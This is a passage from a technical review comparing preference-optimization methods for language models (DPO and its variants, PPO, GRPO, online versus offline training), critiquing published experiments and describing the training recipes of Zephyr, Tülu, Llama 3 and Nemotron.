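SimPO's poor result reflects its settings more than the algorithm. Li ran it with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. A pair's gradient weight in SimPO falls below half its maximum only once the chosen answer's average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by $\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, that threshold is 0.5. With Li's settings it is 5, so a typical token in the chosen answer would have to be about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected answer. The gap in the worked pair is 0.3. Almost no realistic pair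 has a gap near 5, so training keeps pushing to widen the gap long after the ranking is right.

Li says each variant ran at its published defaults, but Meng and colleagues used $\beta$ values from 2 to 10. An earlier paper reported that SimPO collapsed after three epochs at $\beta = 0.1$, and Li's runs also lasted three epochs.

The surprise came at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO went from last to first:

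| Method, 7B | Required format | Number extracted from any text |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Li attributes the reversal to scale, but SimPO leads only when the scorer requires a set answer format. When the scorer extracts a number from the text, DPO leads and SimPO falls to fourth. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal, and on these figures it accounts for SimPO's entire lead over DPO. Formatting can badly distort scores on this benchmark. The untrained 3B model, for example, scores 10.7% when the format is required and 62.9% when the number is extracted.

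Li also trained the 7B models differently, using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, because full training at that size was too expensive. To rule out LoRA as the cause, Li compared both kinds of training at 3B and found almost no difference. However, SimPO scored exactly 6.90% both ways, and SFT scored exactly 18.04% both ways before a rerun of full training. Such matches are unlikely if the two procedures trained different models, so the check is hard to rely on.

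Finally, all this training was on grade-school math. The spread among five methods at 1.5B was 19.3 points there, but only 0.5 on MATH, a harder set of problems, and on three tests of general reasoning. Li takes this as a sign that the choice of algorithm matters only on the trained task, but it could equally mean that a short run on school math barely changes anything else. The study therefore doesn't show which variant makes the best general assistant. It does support the conclusion that, with little or no tuning, replacing DPO's loss with another is unlikely to improve results much and can make them much worse.

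### Adding one component at a time

Comparing whole algorithms doesn't show which of their components caused the differences in results. *RainbowPO* sorted the changes in about ten variants into seven components and added each one to DPO separately. It trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own answers, ranked by ArmoRM, and used GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B to judge the results on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, averaged over the raw and length-controlled rates from both judges.

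| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +1.8 | |
| Margin scaled by the reference model's uncertainty | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Rejection sampling to choose training answers | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Reference model blended with a constant margin | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Constant margin | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| IPO's squared loss | −1.2 | |
| SFT term | | −2.3 |

Length normalization was the only component that raised all four scores. Most of the other effects are too small to distinguish from zero, because the standard errors on GPT-4's verdicts are about 0.8 points for length-controlled win rates and 1.5 for raw ones. The components also interact. Blending the reference model with a margin did not improve plain DPO but helped when length normalization was added.

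The team then combined length normalization, blending and uncertainty scaling into a new variant, RainbowPO, which reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 as judge. About one point of the gain came from changing the learning rate's warm-up, which is unrelated to the loss. The team also chose components and settings by their scores on the same benchmark, which biases the reported result upward.

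Their baselines may be more informative than their new method. After one epoch at comparable settings, SimPO led DPO by 10 points, 48.0% to 38.0%. After three epochs and further tuning, SimPO had barely moved and DPO had risen to 43.7%, so more than half of the lead was gone. Much of the rest depends on how one measures it:

| After three epochs | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | 43.7 | 48.4 | +4.8 |
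| GPT-4 judge, raw | 43.9 | 44.6 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3 70B judge, length-controlled | 60.1 | 60.9 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B judge, raw | 58.2 | 56.5 | −1.7 |

SimPO's answers were about a fifth shorter than DPO's. People who want concise answers may well value that, but it is a narrower advantage than being better overall.

### Settings against methods

The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 team faced the same choice when building a real model. They trained an early SFT version of Tülu 3 on UltraFeedback with several methods and averaged the results over a broad set of benchmarks, not only chat:

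| Method | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 5e-7 | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 5e-7 | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 5e-7 | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5e-7 | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5e-7 | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5e-7 | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5e-7 | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
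| Length-normalized DPO | 1e-7 | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5e-7 | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

The best and worst scores in the table both come from length-normalized DPO and are 10.5 points apart, while the best runs of the three preference methods differ by at most 4.4 points. Cutting training from three epochs to one, with everything else unchanged, raised length-normalized DPO's score by 3.9 points, nearly twice its final lead over plain DPO.

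The team ran length-normalized DPO six times, SimPO twice and DPO once. The six length-normalized runs average 54.1, below DPO's single run. The team sensibly kept the best configuration and tuned it further, but these runs don't show that length normalization made it better. Plain DPO might also have improved with a single epoch or a lower learning rate.

The best learning rate also depends on the data. When the team later trained the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, lowering the learning rate from 5e-7 to 2e-7 raised the average score from 71.1 to 74.4 with one mix of preference data but reduced it from 72.7 to 71.2 with another.

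Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured this sensitivity for DPO alone in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, over grids of learning rates and $\beta$, and compared the results using Elo ratings. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting was 295 points above the worst, which means it had an 84.5% chance of winning a comparison between the two. The best setting was only 176 points above the SFT model, so the worst setting left the model worse than it was before DPO.

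For comparison, SimPO's leads over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in its own paper convert to roughly 30 to 75 Elo points. The conversion is crude because the benchmarks and judges differ, and the 295 points include settings that a competent team would discard. But the team would first have to identify those bad settings, and it can't safely do so by copying a setting from elsewhere. Mahadik and colleagues compared nine settings that they had run at every model size. The setting with the best average score across all benchmarks at 1.7 billion parameters had the worst at 4 billion. On the 8B and 14B models, the best setting for one preference dataset was the worst for another. Validation loss was little help in choosing a setting because it correlated only weakly with benchmark scores. A short trial on the target model was more useful, since the ranking of settings after about 30% of training already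 resembled the final one. Each setting had only one training seed, so some of the reversals may be noise.

These results show that giving every method the same learning rate does not ensure a fair comparison, because that rate may suit one loss and not another. The usual $\beta$ of 0.1 does not always suit even DPO. In grid searches by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.1 for math with Qwen2.5-7B but 0.003 for chat with Llama 3.1 8B. A variant paper that used the default for its DPO baseline in the chat setup would have set $\beta$ more than 30 times too high.

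### Where the studies agree and clash

The next table collects the differences from DPO, in points. The tests use different scales, so the signs are more comparable than the sizes.

| Study and test | IPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RainbowPO*, AlpacaEval 2, one epoch | −3.2 | −2.3 | −15.0 | +10.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Arena-Hard, 8B | +0.1 | | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, math, 14B | −0.5 | | 0.0 | −1.3 |
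| Li, GSM8K, 1.5B | +2.6 | +0.7 | +4.1 | −11.5 |
| Li, GSM8K, 7B | −2.5 | −3.6 | | +2.0 |
| Tülu 3, broad average, best SimPO run | | | | −2.3 |

IPO and KTO perform similarly to DPO, but more often worse than better. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison by number of runs, supports this. It tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs at Google Research, trying three values for each of three settings per algorithm. The runs trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models to summarize Reddit posts and to be helpful and harmless assistants. DPO beat the SFT model in 69% of comparisons on both tasks. IPO beat it in 69% on summaries but 51% on the assistant task, and KTO beat it in 57% on summaries and 59% on the assistant task.

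This evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of runs. Spangher and colleagues implemented DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, so DPO's lead may come from the fresh data rather than its loss function. They evaluated each model on 200 prompts, using a judge that was right only about 70% of the time. If the judge's errors were random, a true gap of 10 points would appear as a gap of about 4.

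The methods don't seem to differ much in how much training data they need. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that all eight reached at least 95% of their full chat score with a tenth of the SFT data. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested DPO and several variants on 13 benchmarks and found that the methods often came close to their best results with a small subset of the training data. Gains on complex reasoning were limited.

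The studies disagree most about SimPO. Its settings explain Li's result at 1.5B but not all of the disagreement, because the Tülu 3 team used $\beta$ values from the range that Meng and colleagues recommend, and SimPO still scored below the SFT model. The choice of benchmark probably explains more. SimPO's clearest leads are on chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4, the kind on which Meng and colleagues reported their gains. The Tülu 3 average also covers knowledge, math and safety, and Meng and colleagues' own Llama 3 model lost 21 points on the math benchmark GSM8K.

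ORPO's swing from last to first is easier to explain, because it comes from the SFT term. The RainbowPO comparison kept the term and started from a model that was already good at chat, which scored 22.9% both before and after ORPO training. Gorbatovski and colleagues started from an SFT model and got one of their best results without the term. When they restored it, ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 24.1% to 13.4%. The term helped in Li's study, because plain SFT on correct solutions beat DPO by 5 points at that size. Whether ORPO looks better than DPO thus depends largely on whether the model can still learn from imitation.

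## Experiments comparing offline with online training

The comparisons so far mostly kept the preference data fixed and changed the loss. Changing where the answers come from has a larger effect. In the most direct test, DPO gained about twice as much on most benchmarks from answers the current model had just generated as from answers collected in advance. Replacing DPO's loss with that of GRPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm, made much less difference.

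### One step of PPO, GRPO and online DPO

PPO, GRPO and online DPO all start a training step by having the policy generate new answers to a batch of prompts. A reward model then scores the answers, or a program does if they can be checked automatically. The methods differ in how they use the scores to update the policy.

PPO compares each score with a forecast. Its critic, a second network, estimates at each token how much reward the answer will earn. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the result was than the critic expected. PPO then maximizes the following quantity, summed over tokens:

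$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version of the policy that generated the answer. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping stops the push on a token's probability once it has risen or fallen by 20% in the intended direction. This lets PPO make several updates on one batch before the answers are too out of date. The step also updates the critic.

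GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek later used to train its reasoning model R1, has no critic. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a math problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in an answer. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

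*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as a loop. Each round samples several answers from the current policy and scores them with a reward model. The best answer becomes "chosen" and the worst "rejected", and training with the ordinary DPO loss produces the updated policy for the next round. An AI judge can replace the reward model, as in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026). In the four-answer example, online DPO would pair the right answer with one of the wrong ones and ignore the other two.

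| Method | Source of answers | Source of scores | Networks updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Any model, before training | People or an AI judge, before training | Policy |
| Online DPO | Current policy | Reward model, AI judge or program | Policy |
| GRPO | Current policy, in groups | Reward model or program | Policy |
| PPO | Current policy | Reward model or program | Policy and critic |

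### DPO against PPO in 2024

By early 2024, models trained with DPO often led academic benchmarks, while the best-known assistants were trained with PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming. It also tested iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects new answers from the latest model, labels them and trains on them.

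| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward-model score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, % of answers safe | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Safety data, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| CodeContests, % solved | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

The first three rows are results for Llama 2 7B, and the last is for Code Llama 34B, which wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. Training on new answers closed much of the gap in dialogue and all of it in safety, but it did not close the gap in helpfulness.

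DPO's score of zero on CodeContests looks more like a failed training run than a limitation of its loss function. The preference pairs came from programs in the dataset, not from the model, and after one epoch the model was writing meaningless snippets. Iterative DPO also scored below SFT on APPS, a second programming benchmark. For APPS, Xu and colleagues used programs the model wrote and labeled them with test cases. But when none of the model's attempts at a problem was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, so part of that data was off-policy too.

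PPO performed best only after considerable tuning. With a batch size of 64, basic PPO cut Code Llama's score on the easiest APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model eventually raised the score to 44.4%.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 2024) found a much smaller difference. They varied the preference data, algorithm, reward model and training prompts separately, starting from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 and averaging scores over 11 benchmarks. PPO beat DPO on each of the five preference datasets they tried, by an average of 0.7 points. Its largest leads over DPO were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it trailed by 2.5 points in truthfulness.

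The choice of training data mattered far more. DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, and training on the worst dataset left the model 5.3 points below its starting average. Increasing the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the PPO model's GSM8K score from 53% to 58%, but its overall average by only 0.6 points. Prompts chosen to match the test improved math scores but had little or no effect on the overall average.

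Neither study can say why PPO won, because PPO differs from DPO in both its loss and its data.

### Why new answers help

In the usual setup, the reward model used for online training learns from the same preference pairs that DPO would use directly. The online method therefore has no extra human judgments, so it isn't obvious that it should outperform DPO.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the benefit of fresh data depends on how much the model has to change. When the reward favored the shortest possible answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, PPO learned faster from small batches collected often than from large batches that went stale. When the reward favored answers of average length, which the model already wrote, the freshness of the data made little difference.

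They also studied the "negative gradient", the part of DPO's training that lowers the probability of rejected answers. SFT on the preferred answers has no such part, and offline DPO beat it when the best answers were unlikely under the starting model. On-policy DPO, which combines the negative gradient with new answers from the model being trained, did better still and even beat PPO in the length tests. The problems were small and artificial, but the results were an early sign that DPO's loss could work well with better data. Wang and colleagues later found that the negative gradient plays a different role in PPO and GRPO, where it counteracts the rise in probability of the answers the model eventually gives. They suggest that this keeps the model exploring.

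Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind, including most of the *Generalized Preference Optimization* team, compared online and offline training more directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used IPO's loss for both, so that only the source of the answers differed. In place of human judges, an 11-billion-parameter preference model labeled the data and judged the final policies, most of which had 770 million parameters.

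Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks, and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The tuning favored offline training, for which they tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed configuration. They then tested five explanations for the gap:

- **More varied data.** They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model offline on the same pairs in random order. This barely helped, except on one task. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, and a little shuffling did no harm.
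- **Better answers.** Pairs written by the final online policy, which was much stronger, improved the offline model only slightly over SFT.
- **More accurate judgments.** Offline policies became *better* than online ones at telling which answer in a dataset pair was preferred, yet they wrote worse answers.
- **The contrastive loss.** The gap mostly remained when they replaced IPO with SFT on the winning answer. With this loss, however, the shuffled data matched online training.
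- **Model size.** Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap, but slowly.

In the shuffling experiment, the shuffled data covers exactly the same answers as the online run. Poor coverage, which Song and colleagues identify in their theorem as the weakness of offline training, therefore can't be the whole explanation. With IPO's loss, training seems to require answers that resemble what the model would write at that point. Consistent with this, offline data worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model. However, the models were small even for 2024, and a simulated judge is more consistent than people are.

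### Varying how often the model is synchronized

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a paper from a team at Meta, measures the effect of stale data on a more capable model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One copy of the model writes answers, and another is trained on them. The first copy receives the second's weights every $s$ updates. Training is online if $s = 1$ and offline if the weights are never copied, and the paper calls anything in between semi-online.

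Even the offline pairs came from the starting model's answers, so they were on-policy when training began. The study therefore measures the effect of the data becoming off-policy as the model changes, not the effect of using answers from other models.

The Meta team trained separate models for math and chat. For math, a program checked the final answer, and each DPO pair combined a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one. For chat, the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers. In the table, the judge for each chat benchmark is in parentheses.

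| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 Turbo) | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4 Turbo) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | | | | |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | | | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
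| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement in math, and between a quarter and a half in chat. Semi-online DPO recovered nearly all of the difference. In math, synchronizing every 100 updates worked as well as synchronizing after every update. In chat, synchronizing every 10 updates came close to online DPO on three of the four measures, but trailed by 7 points on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. The team found synchronizing every 100 updates too unstable for chat.

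When training used newly generated answers, the choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less. GRPO scored within a point of online DPO on both math tests. Online DPO led on three of the four chat measures, and GRPO led on the fourth.

Much of the gap between offline DPO and online reinforcement learning seems to come from stale data, and little of it from DPO's loss. This affects how to interpret the 2024 comparisons with PPO, because PPO trained on new answers and offline DPO on old ones.

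The experiment has two flaws, each affecting a different task. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, or about 48 passes. Offline DPO trained on the same pairs in every pass, while online DPO trained on newly generated answers, so some of the gap may come from repetition. The team reduced this problem by keeping each run's best checkpoint. Repetition should matter far less in the math task, which had more than 250,000 training problems. But in math, the semi-online and online runs also updated DPO's reference model at each synchronization, while the offline run and all the chat runs kept it frozen. Offline training did worse on both tasks, so neither flaw is likely to explain the whole result, though the study covers only one 8-billion-parameter model.

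The team also tried changing the loss in the math runs. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one made no substantial difference, and neither did adding GRPO's loss to DPO's. The log-likelihood term from Pang and colleagues, a remedy for likelihood displacement, didn't help either, because the chosen answers' log-probabilities hardly fell in these runs. At least one popular modification of DPO may therefore mostly compensate for a problem of offline data.

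The choice of training tasks had a much clearer effect. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both math and chat raised it to 57.3, and the resulting model also scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 than the chat-only model.

### How stale the data can be

The Meta team ran GRPO only fully online, but experiments from 2026 suggest that it also works with moderately stale data. GRPO typically makes about four updates per batch of answers, according to *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026). *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment with 32 updates per batch, using a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K. With standard clipping, two runs scored 53.8% and 52.1%, compared with 52.6% for on-policy training. Ignoring the staleness lowered the scores to 48.1% and 49.1%. Weighting tokens by $\rho_t$ without clipping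 was no better, at 48.0% and 46.3%, because a few tokens whose probabilities had changed a lot received extreme weights.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested longer delays on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. As the staleness setting rose from 16 to 64, none of GRPO's benchmark scores fell by more than 0.3 points. These results agree with Meta's finding that training doesn't have to be fully online, and extend it to a second loss.

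In the same paper, keeping the reference model frozen lowered the score of the paper's own method by 13.6 points but affected GRPO much less. That method builds the reference model into its training target, as DPO does, while GRPO uses it only in a separate penalty. Some of offline DPO's deficit in Meta's math result may therefore come from its frozen reference model.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a narrower experiment that points to another weakness of offline training. A model had to give audio settings in a fixed format. It broke the format when trained with offline DPO at low $\beta$, but always kept to it when trained with GRPO, even with no KL penalty. GRPO penalized every malformed answer the model wrote during training, while the offline pairs provided no such correction.

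*Humanline* is the main challenge to Meta's conclusion, reporting that a modified loss can make up for the disadvantage of offline data. In its chat tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, ordinary online training had a win rate 1.3 to 1.6 times that of offline training. Regularly updating the reference model to a recent copy of the policy and clipping each token's log-ratio together removed this gap for the offline versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO. In math, the modified GRPO could collect new answers up to 64 times less often without losing accuracy.

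The result holds only if the offline answers are already fairly likely under the starting model, so a loss of this kind can't make arbitrary data useful. The paper justifies the changes with prospect theory, assuming that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary gambles. That is a large assumption, and clipping could be a simpler explanation, since it also kept stale data harmless in the GSM8K experiment. Under either explanation, the loss can matter when it is designed to handle stale data. IPO, ORPO and SimPO address other problems and have no comparable mechanism.

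### The case for offline training

Offline training remains attractive because it avoids generating text during training, which is usually the slow part. *Humanline* reports that its offline runs were up to six times faster. Meta cited lower compute requirements as a reason for choosing DPO for Llama 3.

Online training can also be unstable. The Meta team saw DPO runs suddenly diverge and had to adjust the optimizer. In math training, online DPO sometimes collapsed into very short answers when the team didn't update the reference model. The model's choice of next token became much less varied during online and semi-online math training, and the team's attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Offline training on a fixed dataset at least lets a team rerun an experiment on exactly the same answers.

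DPO runs need less computing power than PPO runs, which also makes it easier to compare datasets. Ivison and colleagues tested 14 datasets with DPO but only five with PPO, and cut the larger datasets to about 61,000 examples to save computing power. The dataset affected their scores far more than the algorithm did, so a team with limited computing power might reasonably prefer many DPO runs to a few PPO runs.

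The savings are larger when each answer takes many steps to produce, as with agents that search the web. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains such an agent with offline DPO to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. The SFT model attempts each task several times, and each of the two best attempts is paired with the two worst, giving about 21,000 pairs in all. These pairs are on-policy at the start of training, like those in Meta's offline runs. Repeating the process with the updated model would take more compute, but it would bring the method closer to the semi-online training that worked nearly as well as online DPO.

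## Training recipes published in 2023 and 2024

Developers who published their training recipes in 2023 and 2024 mostly used the original DPO loss, in some cases with one addition. None of the seven recipes covered here uses IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO as a complete algorithm. Only NVIDIA used a complete variant, which it had developed itself.

A technical report is good evidence of what a team did but weaker evidence of why. Teams rarely publish the comparisons behind their choice of method, and they may have kept the first one that worked.

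### Zephyr and Tülu 2

DPO caught on only after a small team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, combined suitable data with an unusually low learning rate. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations from UltraChat and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. In each pair, the chosen answer was the one GPT-4 had rated highest, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other three. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and the learning rate to 5e-7, and trained for three epochs. Their experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 chips.

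The resulting model, Zephyr-7B, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained with RLHF on human preferences. In an ablation, the model scored 6.64 after SFT on UltraChat alone. One epoch of DPO raised the score to 7.00, while another epoch of SFT, on the best UltraFeedback answers, lowered it to 6.19. DPO without prior SFT reached only 4.76. On AlpacaEval, one epoch of DPO added only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, although Tunstall and colleagues describe its gain as large on both of their chat benchmarks.

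"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" (2023) reports that the model ranked the training pairs perfectly after one epoch of DPO, a clear sign of overfitting. Training for two more epochs still improved its chat scores. IPO was designed to prevent this kind of overfitting, but it did no visible harm here. However, the tests covered helpfulness, and the paper left safety to future work.

A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied Zephyr's settings to Tülu 2, a family of models built on Llama 2. To their surprise, the same learning rate and $\beta$ worked at 70 billion parameters. DPO raised the 70B model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 86.6% to 95.1%, but its average over seven benchmarks fell from 73.8 to 72.1. All of that drop came from TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, where the score fell from 53.6 to 35.8. UltraFeedback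 is almost entirely in English, which may explain the loss.

Both recipes used plain DPO. This is weak evidence about the variants, because IPO was brand new and KTO, ORPO and SimPO did not exist yet.

### Llama 3

Llama 3 is a better test, because Meta was competing directly with the leading closed labs. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta judged it to be on par with GPT-4 across a variety of tasks. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), post-training ran for six rounds, each with these steps:

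1. Annotators compared answers from two different models, rated how strongly they preferred one, and sometimes edited it to make it better still.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data collected so far.
3. The best recent chat model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best one. This step is called rejection sampling.
4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on those answers, along with synthetic and human-written examples.
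5. Meta ran DPO on the fine-tuned model, mainly using the newest preference data.

At each training stage, Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

The newest preference data was only partly on-policy. It came from the best models of the previous rounds, but the two answers in a pair came from different models, which could have different data mixes and training recipes. Meta used recent batches because they better matched the model in training. Its six rounds involved far fewer updates than the semi-online experiments but had the same aim. Meta also discarded pairs in which annotators found the chosen answer only slightly or marginally better.

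The DPO stage used the usual $\beta$ of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-5, which is 20 times Zephyr's and the same as Meta used for SFT on its largest models. The description of this stage gives no batch size, so it is hard to tell how aggressive the learning rate was.

Meta made two changes to the loss. The first was to leave out formatting tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a message. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so DPO raises their probability in one and lowers it in the other. Meta saw models repeat the ends of their answers or stop abruptly, and suspected that this conflict was the cause. Meta credited no earlier paper for the fix in its report. Saini and colleagues' 2026 variant, which leaves out common words, extends much the same idea.

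The second change was a log-likelihood term on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, to stop that answer's probability from falling. If Meta divided the term by the answer's length, as Pang and colleagues did, it would add 0.14 to the worked pair's DPO loss of 0.474. Meta cites Pang and colleagues for this term, so its uptake is well documented, though the idea did not spread far, since several of those researchers worked at Meta. Meta writes that both changes made training more stable, but gives no measurements of either effect.

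### Why Meta chose DPO over PPO

Meta also tried PPO and other on-policy algorithms. It found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing a set number of paragraphs. Meta doesn't give scores for this comparison or describe how much it tuned each method. The 2024 academic comparisons of DPO and PPO favored PPO, in one case only after considerable tuning, so Meta's result may partly reflect how much it tuned each.

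DPO let Meta avoid the reinforcement learning loop, which the company considered less stable and harder to scale. The usual argument for DPO is that it avoids training a reward model, but Meta trained one anyway and used it to select SFT data from many sampled answers.

Meta included a margin term in the loss for Llama 2's reward model but removed it for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew. Several DPO variants, including SimPO and ODPO, add a margin to the same kind of loss. Meta's result suggests that such refinements matter less to a developer with plenty of data, though the evidence is indirect because it comes from a reward model rather than a chat model.

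### DPO in Llama 3's safety and vision training

Meta used DPO to supplement SFT in safety training. It first mixed safety examples into the SFT data, then added adversarial and borderline prompts to the DPO data. Adversarial prompts are written to elicit harmful answers, while borderline prompts look similar but should get a helpful reply. Meta wanted to reduce harmful answers without making the model refuse reasonable requests. It adjusted the mix for each model size because smaller models needed a larger share of safety data.

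Pairs worked particularly well when the two answers were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning their numerical representations had little in common. This fits the later finding by Razin and colleagues that DPO on very similar answers can undo safety training. Meta doesn't specify which embeddings it used, so its measure of similarity may differ from theirs.

Meta trained an experimental vision version of Llama 3 with DPO, updating the reference model during training with a moving average of the policy's weights. Human evaluators preferred the results to those with a frozen reference model. The method closely resembles TR-DPO, but Meta cites no source for it. Meta also had not released the vision models when it published the recipe, so this doesn't count as uptake here.

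### Nemotron-4 and NVIDIA's own variant

NVIDIA departed furthest from plain DPO. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports a human evaluation in which the company's 340-billion-parameter chat model beat a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on 28% of prompts, tied on 47% and lost on 25%.

NVIDIA started with DPO and saw likelihood displacement, even when the chosen answer was good. Long training also tended to improve one benchmark while worsening another. Where there was no known correct answer, the team used its reward model to keep only pairs with a high-quality chosen answer. It also added an SFT term on the chosen answers, which it considered especially important because the answers did not come from the reference model. This agrees with the later Meta experiment, in which a similar term didn't help with fresh answers.

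NVIDIA then switched to its own algorithm, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). DPO only uses the fact that one answer is better, and pushes just as hard against a rejected answer that is nearly as good as against a terrible one. RPO instead tries to match the gap between the reward model's scores, $s_w$ and $s_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}} = q \log \frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}, \qquad p = \sigma(\beta h), \quad q = \sigma\big(\eta\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

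Here $p$ is the policy's implied probability that the chosen answer is better, and $q$ is the reward model's. The constant $\eta$ scales the reward gap, and NVIDIA set it to 1. For the worked pair, $p$ is 0.622. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, $q$ is 0.881, the loss is 0.168, and training widens the margin. If the gap is only 0.2, $q$ is 0.550 and training narrows the margin. Like IPO, RPO therefore widens the margin only up to a target and narrows it beyond that, but RPO's target differs from pair to pair. Setting $q = 1$ for every pair gives the DPO loss.

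NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO, each starting from the previous round's model and using it as the new reference. It published scores after every stage:

| After | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
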